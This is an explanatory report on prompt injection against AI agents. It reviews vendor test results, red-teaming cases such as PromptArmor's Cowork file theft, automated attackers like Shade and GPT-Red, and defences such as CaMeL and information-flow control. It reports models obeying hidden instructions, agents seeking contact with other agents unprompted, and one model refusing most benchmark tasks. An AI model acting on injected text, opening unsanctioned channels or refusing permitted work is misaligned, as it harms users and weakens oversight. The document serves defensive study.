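OpenAI first looked at the reasoning its models wrote while working on difficult hacking exercises like those in the incident. In 43 per cent of the sampled attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4 per cent and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 per cent.

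In the other test, the user gave a model a browsing task and didn't ask it to talk to anyone. The model had no internet connection, but it could reach a simulated message board on the same computer, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access.

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the board | at least 97.5% | at least 97.5% |
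| Interacted with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behavior, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The improvement is still large, and it may be partly due to GPT-Red, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist that system's injected instructions. But Astra interacted with the board in more than a quarter of the runs, and a message can leak information even when the agent refuses requests posted on the board.

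OpenAI also noticed during internal testing that its agents communicated with other agents working for the same user in Codex. Neither test measures this communication. It may often be harmless or even useful, but it creates connections that the user didn't set up and might not think to monitor.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Microsoft has come closer than most to testing agents under real conditions. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) examines what goes wrong when agents interact at scale. According to *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, a blog post about the work, the researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents ran continuously. Each agent represented a person and interacted with the others through forums, direct messages, a marketplace and a reputation system.

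Microsoft reports that single malicious messages spread through the network and that even models like GPT-5 struggled. In its earlier simulated marketplace, strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune to prompt injection. A model that does well in one setting can apparently do badly in another, but the two tests differed in more than network size, and Microsoft's examples are different models. The attackers were researchers, so the result shows that a working network is vulnerable but not that criminals exploit such networks.

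Some of the weak points exist in released products. Antipov describes a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox that let an attacker redirect the server to internal addresses or outside ones of their choice. Google rated its severity at 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. A flaw in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7 let attackers insert text into a database query, but it scored only 2.7. Both are ordinary software faults that a misled agent could help an attacker reach.

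Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak, is the best place to look for self-copying instructions in real use. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its activity and found several attempts to spread them, but no sign that any had been very successful.

They had similar trouble in a local copy of the site, where their usual method produced no text that kept spreading through posts. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the text, and reposts weakened it further. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after adding conventional malware. When an agent ran the attacker's installation script, the script overwrote the agent's standing instructions with the full text, so the attack no longer depended on the agent to copy the text accurately.

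## How often attacks succeed against current agents

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. In results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, hidden instructions never succeeded in a browser test with the company's strongest safeguards on, against attacks developed on an older model. They succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts in a coding test without the added safeguards, against an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios.

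### How a test produces a rate

A tester first writes scenarios, each with an ordinary task for the agent and a goal for the attacker. For example, the procurement agent might have to summarise the morning's email while the attacker tries to replace Harrow's bank details through an instruction hidden in one of the messages. The agent works in a simulated office, and a program then checks whether the bank details have changed.

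Testers can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In a browser test from July 2026, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 without added safeguards. The attacks succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios (62.8 per cent). The per-attempt rate is more useful to a company that expects a single stray attack, and the per-scenario rate to one that expects an attacker to keep trying.

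Tests can use fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed test reuses a stored set of attacks, so it is easy to repeat and every model faces the same ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attacks in response to the particular model or defence.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Many of Anthropic's products run probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Since September, Anthropic's tests have also included fallbacks, in which a classifier passes requests that might involve hacking or biology to an older model, so the results for Claude Fable 5.1 partly reflect the behavior of Opus 4.8.

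Testers usually make sure that the agent sees the attack, so the success rates measure how often attacks work once they reach the agent. Anthropic, for example, chose its browser scenarios so that the model always encountered the hidden instruction. In real use, an agent might never open the page that contains it.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

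probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the attacker has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 200.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show that the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 85.9 per cent after ten attempts and virtually 100 per cent after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

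These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If this one did too, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. The formula fails because it gives every scenario the same p. If scenario i has its own probability pᵢ, then

expected share of scenarios beaten = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

For more than one attempt, this is lower than the first formula's result unless all the scenarios are equally easy. Suppose that attacks never work in three of the 14 scenarios and work 22.7 per cent of the time in each of the other 11. One attempt succeeds 17.8 per cent of the time on average, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeds in 78.6 per cent of the scenarios, as in the test. Nearly all the increase comes in the first 20 attempts. The real scenarios surely didn't divide so neatly into two groups, but their probabilities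 must have varied a great deal.

The average of 17.8 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed against any particular agent. A persistent attacker will probably succeed within a day if the procurement agent resembles one of the easy scenarios, but may give up if it resembles one of the three in which every attack failed. Even those three may not be completely safe, because an attack that works 1.5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 200 times in a row.

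In the September computer-use test, which model looks safer also depends on whether we count successful attacks or the scenarios in which they occurred. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, while attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice, in two different scenarios. These numbers are too small to show that either model is safer.

In a coding test, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts without any safeguards. VentureBeat concludes that agents are safest in narrow, constrained settings and most vulnerable in broad, autonomous ones. This is plausible because an agent that can click anything on a screen gives an attacker more ways to manipulate it. But the attacks may also have failed because the attacker was not good enough, and stronger attackers have since succeeded against newer Claude models in coding tests.

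### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. It used attacks from these competitions to build a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, working with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attackers tried to make the models take serious actions that are hard to undo, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making a payment.

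In a test in July, an attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5 per cent, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent. The comparison may have favoured the other companies, because their public services could include safeguards that the Claude models lacked in the test.

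By September Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic's results included fallbacks. The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent, but the change in the test is enough to explain the rise, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0 per cent comes from the September version, so the comparable figure for Opus 5 is 4.8 per cent, not 2.0.

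| Model | Version of the test | One attempt | 15 attempts, predicted by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

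The formula overestimates every rate, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is expected if attacks succeed much more easily in some scenarios than in others. Rounding explains most of the gap for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in five of its 7,124 runs, or 0.07 per cent, and with that figure the formula predicts 1.05 per cent.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in scenarios where it operated a graphical interface. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent in those scenarios, 0.3 per cent in coding and 0.0 per cent in tool use. The tool-use figure is the most relevant to the procurement agent, which works through tool calls.

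TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results from OpenAI's own tests of its models. When the attack came directly from the user, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Luna did slightly better than Sol here, but much worse on Gray Swan's July benchmark, where its 15-attempt rate was 43.9 per cent. Since the two tests rank the three models differently, even though one company made them all, a buyer would learn very little from comparing a figure from OpenAI's test with one from Anthropic's.

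Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in November. The model a company upgrades to doesn't necessarily resist attacks better. Opus 5 came out after Claude Sonnet 5, but in the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

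A filter can block every attack in a fixed test set by learning their wording, but an attacker who sees the filter at work will reword the attack. A fixed test set therefore can't show whether a defence stops an attack's method or only recognises its phrasing.

Fixed attacks also tend to work best on the models they were written for. Entrants in Gray Swan's competition tailor their attacks to its target models, and those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competition. Anthropic now leaves the target models out of its comparisons for this reason. This makes the comparisons fairer, but the remaining models face only attacks designed for other models, so their measured attack success rates are probably lower than an attacker targeting them specifically would achieve.

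In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, now attacks Claude models in a similar way. It combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers to improve its attacks. In the September coding test, it had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports results for an older version of Shade and for a stronger one that trained for longer on more varied attacks. All the models in these results could reason before acting.

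| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Each column covers the same models and scenarios. With a better attacker, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent, and it fell from second best to worst among the models. Probes helped a lot, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in 36.

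Fallbacks make the results for Fable 5.1 hard to interpret. About 64 per cent of its requests in the stronger test went to Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack came through those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be very resistant, but the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most dangerous attacks. Customers get both models, so 56.87 per cent is the relevant figure for an agent without probes.

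Fallbacks also seem to have made Opus 5 easier to attack. In July, without them, the older version of Shade succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts. In September, when fallbacks sent 57 per cent of the requests to Opus 4.8, the rate was 2.68 per cent. Anthropic had added the fallbacks to prevent misuse by customers, but they also gave outsiders a weaker model to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

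Anthropic regards these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Shade practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks discovery with every failure. This is a fair reason not to treat 90.93 per cent as a forecast. But a real attacker can pay for access to the same model and practise in private without alerting anyone. Many companies also use the same coding products, so an attacker can guess much of the set-up.

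The older version of Shade was also at a disadvantage against Opus 5, because Gray Swan trained it on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. It had adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5.

### Is browser injection solved?

Anthropic's browser results look closest to a solution. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in July, or against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios in September. Across all models in the September test with auto mode on, only one attempt succeeded, against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

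Most of this protection can come from the safeguards. In the July test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 scenarios. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards. A developer who builds a browser agent on one of these models without similar safeguards can't expect every attack to fail.

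The July result with auto mode, no successes in 129 scenarios, still allows for a small true success rate. If an attacker could succeed in a share q of all similar scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in n randomly chosen scenarios would be (1 − q)ⁿ. With 129 scenarios, that chance falls below 5 per cent only when q is above about 2.3 per cent, so a true rate of one scenario in 50 would be compatible with the result. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would overstate the evidence, because the ten attempts in each scenario have a lot in common.

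A bigger limitation is that Anthropic developed the September set of attacks by testing against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used it on newer models. The test shows that attacks which worked on an older model rarely work on a newer one with safeguards, but not how the newer system would hold up against someone who studied it. Anthropic used to report results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model for rewards, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

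Outside researchers have broken into Anthropic's agent products. In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, the security company PromptArmor found a way to steal those files. According to VentureBeat, the researchers hid an instruction in a document that looked like a skill. Claude then sent confidential data out through Anthropic's own web domain, which the sandbox allowed it to contact. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

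Those models are now old, so the case is weak evidence of whether Opus 5 would follow the same instruction. But the theft also relied on an approved route for sending data out, which would remain open even with a more resistant model. In August, after Anthropic had published its July result, Zenity demonstrated an attack in which an email led Claude in Chrome to share a user's Google Drive. The demonstration contradicts Anthropic's result only if auto mode was on, but it shows that a person using a browser agent could still be at risk.

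Willison also objected to Anthropic telling Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. He thought it unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers. A purchasing clerk who sees the agent open a shared folder, for example, has little chance of knowing whether a supplier's email caused it.

These tests support the claim that a current Claude model with all its safeguards on will stop most attacks that someone has already used on older models. Nobody has shown that it will stop a skilled attacker who prepares for it, and Shade's results in coding are a reason to doubt that it will.

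### From a rate to a number of successes

A rate becomes easier to judge once it is multiplied by a number of attacks. If N hostile attempts reach an agent and each succeeds with an average probability p, then

expected number of successes = N·p

Unlike the formula for at least one success, this one doesn't need the attempts to be independent.

Suppose the procurement agent reads 20 hostile emails or web pages a month, or 240 a year, each as well made as an attack in Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs in that benchmark. At that rate, the company should expect about one successful attack every six years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 15 per cent.

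An attacker can profit at the same rate by targeting many agents. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A fraudster who reaches 100,000 agents like this one should expect about 70 successes. If each success diverts a payment of €620, the fraudster makes about €43,000, even though a typical victim could have gone years without trouble.

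The estimate depends heavily on who is attacking. Google found that most malicious instructions on public websites were crude, so the average hostile page is probably less effective than a benchmark attack, and 0.17 successes a year may be too high. But if all 240 attempts came from an attacker as well prepared as the stronger version of Shade, and the agent was as vulnerable as Fable 5.1 with probes in the coding test, the company should expect about 31 successes a year.

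Successful attacks are also likely to come in clusters. An attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, against the same company and others with the same software. Most companies might therefore see no successful attacks for years, while an unlucky one has several in a week.

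## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

If N hostile attempts reach an agent in a year, each succeeds with average probability p, and each success costs L on average, then

expected yearly loss = N·p·L

Training and filters lower p, the chance that the model follows a hidden instruction. Fixed plans, narrow permissions and human approval mostly lower L, the harm a misled agent can do. Lowering L has an advantage when p is unknown. With 240 hostile attempts a year, the rates measured for Claude Fable 5.1 imply between 0.17 and 31 successes, or losses of about €100 to €19,000 at €620 each. If the payments server pays only accounts on the company's own supplier list, a payment to a fraudster's account fails whichever rate is right.

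### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models through self-play, with the attacker and defenders training at the same time. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. The defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, but keeps it out of its products.

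In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

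The training helped. One family of attacks imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes an outsider's text for its own. The success rates of these attacks reached 95 per cent or more against GPT-5.1 but were below 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

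Much of this evidence comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which Sol had trained against. Gray Swan's attacks came from human competitors and still beat Sol within 15 attempts 20 per cent of the time. Training also does not guarantee that a model will resist any particular attack.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter examines text before the agent reads it and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. A company can add one to a model it didn't train. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and six other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The paper compared the benchmark's fixed attacks with attacks that a language model revised over six rounds, based only on how often each version had worked.

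On an agent running GPT-4o mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the revised attacks succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6 per cent for fixed attacks to 33.4 per cent for revised ones. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text the agent needed. A strict filter might delete a supplier's request to quote the order number on a payment.

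The user's wording made a large difference. With PIGuard on, revised attacks succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user stated the action and all its details, and 54.2 per cent when the user left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The attacker can then write an ordinary-looking item for the list, so the filter has no suspicious phrasing to find. A maintenance manager who asks for 200 bearings from Harrow at the contract price is therefore safer than one who asks the agent to deal with whatever Harrow has sent. The PIGuard figures come from a small, old model. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attacks only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence, so a filter had few attacks left to stop.

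### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, takes the choice of actions away from any model that has read outside text. It builds on an idea that Willison published in 2023, to split the agent into a privileged model that can direct tools and a quarantined model that can't. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

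1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
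4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the company's policy for that tool, and stops the call if they break it.

For the bearings, a simplified plan might be:

```python
price = contract_price("Harrow", "6204", 200)
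page  = read_page(other_supplier)
offer = quarantined_model("Unit price and delivery date?", page)

if offer.price < price and offer.delivery <= deadline:
    tell_manager("Cheaper offer found", offer)
else:
    quote   = request_quotation("Harrow", "6204", 200)
    account = quarantined_model("Bank account?", quote)
    pay(account, 200 * price)
```

Suppose the other supplier's page contains the hidden demand for a €480 deposit. The quarantined model may treat the demand as genuine, but it has no payments tool. Whatever it writes goes into the variable `offer`, which the privileged model doesn't read. The plan has no step that pays a deposit, and text on the page can't add one.

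Now suppose that a fraudster has changed the bank account in Harrow's quotation. The plan already includes a payment, so the fraudster doesn't need to add a step. The interpreter has labelled `account` as coming from an outside quotation, so the payment stops if the company's policy accepts only accounts from its own supplier records. Without such a policy, CaMeL would pay the fraudster. The policy would also block a genuine account from the quotation, so a better plan would take the account from the company's records. Labels also protect the contract price, since a policy can forbid any message to an outsider that contains a value only company staff may read.

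Finally, suppose the page offers the bearings at €2.40 with delivery in three days, but both the price and the delivery time are false. The program compares the numbers, takes its first branch and reports a cheaper offer to the manager. The page contained no instruction, and every step followed the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and count it as permitted behavior, because CaMeL guarantees only that outside text can't add actions to the plan, not that the values the plan uses are true. CaMeL also trusts the tool descriptions from which the privileged model writes its plan, so it doesn't stop tool poisoning.

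### What a fixed plan costs

Planning in advance blocks attacks, but it also causes some ordinary tasks to fail. The program above has no step for answering Harrow's question about rubber seals, so the original purchase would stall. Most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined failed for this reason. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the exact dates or machine requested and returned something close, and the parent continued its plan with the wrong data.

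For their main test, the researchers adapted AgentDojo for an orchestrator with two to four subagents. They ran it without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with their extension, Multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
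| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

The completion rates for Fable 5 exclude 52 of the 97 tasks because the model refused them even when there was no attack. It may have detected that the benchmark was a security test.

Running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, and Multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. But GPT-5.5 had already resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so in this test Multi-CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by 20.6 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. The test used only fixed attacks, so a company that expects attackers to adapt could still find the added protection worth the loss in completed tasks.

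The researchers conclude that stronger models lose fewer points when a defence is added. Newer models did lose fewer than older ones, but the order of the two strongest depends on the test. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Multi-CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score by 20.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 8.0.

CaMeL also slows agents down. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) found in *ToolFence* that it took 12.95 times as long as an undefended agent on a subset of tasks. At that rate, a 20-second lookup would take more than four minutes.

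### Why protecting each agent isn't enough

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent test all succeeded because an agent treats messages from its orchestrator as user requests, even when they contain untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contains a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handle this text as data in a variable, but the orchestrator's program then pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model reads the hidden instruction as part of the request and plans the email.

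Multi-CaMeL splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it moves between agents. An orchestrator could therefore tell a payments agent to pay the supplier in the attached record, but it couldn't copy the supplier's own words into that instruction.

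The proof behind Multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged as a tree, where each has one parent. It doesn't cover agents that message each other freely or share a memory. The current interpreter can also miss a dependency that runs through a condition. If a program sets `approved` to true only when a web page shows the goods are in stock, the page determines the value, but `approved` may keep its trusted label.

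### Successors and the question of who writes the rules

Several designs from 2026 try to keep CaMeL's protection with fewer drawbacks. ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, lets the agent work in its usual loop and checks each proposed call. A separate model first uses the user's request to derive rules for what the task allows, including where each argument may come from. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, ToolFence allows that payment but blocks a payment of the same amount to an account taken from another message. When the agent needs a step that the rules don't cover, another isolated model decides whether to allow it.

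On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2 per cent to zero. It lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 percentage points and made runs take 1.63 times as long as they did without a defence. This is a much better trade-off than CaMeL's, but the protection is less certain because ToolFence lets a model grant new permissions, and the model could grant a wrong one.

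*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested what happens when the agent's own model writes its security rules, using 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own machines. The model writes a list of permitted tool calls in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, a planned sequence of calls with a checklist of arguments in DRIFT, and the program that carries out the task in CaMeL.

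| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Some defences have a model write a list of what the agent is allowed to do, and mistakes in that list let attacks through. This happened with Progent on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL instead has the model write the program that carries out the task, and mistakes in the program mostly make the task fail. On one model, CaMeL had no working program in 68 per cent of runs.

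CapLite takes the rules from the tools' formal definitions instead. Before reading any outside text, the model commits to every action that will change something, and ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount and destination appears in the user's own request. No attack succeeded, and the agent used fewer tokens than one without a defence, but it completed less than half as many tasks. The manager's request for 200 bearings contains neither Harrow's bank account nor the total of €620, so CapLite would have to ask about both. CapLite also leaves the text of messages and the agent's final answer unprotected.

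Other successors differ in where they put the checks. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the plan before it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent keep its tools after reading untrusted text but restricts which calls it can then make. Both this design and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks, even without extra policies, so that test doesn't show which is more secure. In *APPA* (2026), the model can propose any call but can't authorise it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one request to the next, warns that detailed policies protect only as well as they are written; a company with 50 tools may need 50 correct ones.

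### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a case of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking where data may go. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the version for agents. Every piece of data has a label for integrity, either trusted or untrusted, and one for confidentiality, the set of people who may read it. If z derives from x and y, then

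label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ means "the more restrictive combination". For integrity, the result is untrusted if either input is. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If purchasing and legal staff may read a contract, and purchasing and engineering staff may read a drawing, then only purchasing staff may read a summary of the two.

Two rules cover most tool calls. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data out if every recipient is allowed to read that data. If the data is labelled correctly and the rules are correct, no injected instruction, however persuasive, can make the agent issue a payment or send the contract price to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

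Restrictions accumulate, a problem researchers call label creep. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that every output depends on everything the model has read. Under that assumption, after the procurement agent opens one supplier's page, all its later decisions count as untrusted and it can't pay for anything on its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open problem the choice of which parts of the context to label separately.

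FIDES, a Microsoft design, delays the problem by keeping untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model open a variable when it has to, but doing so restricts every later action. An approved exception can lift a restriction, and whoever approves it takes over responsibility for the text. Labels stay with a value even when the quarantined model processes it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), that model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address is still labelled untrusted.

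Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how label creep spreads through teams of agents. They used random tasks of 20 tool calls, without language models, and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some. With five agents and four sensitive calls, that share was about five percentage points higher when everything passed through a central orchestrator than when the agents were linked directly. Data that only one agent needs places restrictions on the orchestrator and on every agent it forwards the data to.

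More direct links therefore preserve more usefulness, but they also let a self-copying instruction reach more agents and give the company more channels to watch. Five fully connected agents have 10 channels, and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents helped without adding links, though no arrangement removed the problem.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that needs no labels. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

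- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, use sensitive systems and make changes should work under supervision, such as human approval. This rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to actions. The fraudulent €480 deposit involves an untrusted page, a sensitive payment system and a change to the company's bank balance, so the rule requires approval.

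The procurement agent has all three properties, and the company can remove any one. Without A, it would read only messages from verified suppliers and would miss messages from new ones. Without B, it could search the web but couldn't see contracts or pay. Without C, it could read everything and draft an order, but a person would have to send it. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the contracts.

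The rule prevents the worst outcomes of an injection if someone classifies the tools correctly. Meta acknowledges that it doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer or stop users from confirming warnings without reading them. The rule can also fail when agents work together. For example, a subagent with A and C may search the web while an orchestrator with B and C makes payments. Each satisfies the rule alone, but the orchestrator gains A when it reads the subagent's report, so it then has all three.

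### Narrow permissions, checked at every call

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its current task needs. It limits what a misled agent can do, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a poisoned tool or an ordinary mistake. The procurement agent, for example, needs to read bearing contracts but not edit them, and to pay only listed suppliers.

Limits on single actions don't prevent the harm that many small actions can add up to. The company requires confirmation only for payments above €500, so a fraudster could collect €480 twenty times, or €9,600, without anyone being asked to confirm a payment. A limit of €1,000 a day on all unconfirmed payments would stop the third such payment in a day.

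In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, with new ones issued only when an agent needs them for a high-impact action. They also recommend that a central service check permission at every request. In their example, a support agent received broad access when it started and kept relying on that initial approval. After an attacker compromised its scheduling tool, the agent kept using account functions that should have required a new check each time, and the attacker moved on to agents that handled billing and refunds.

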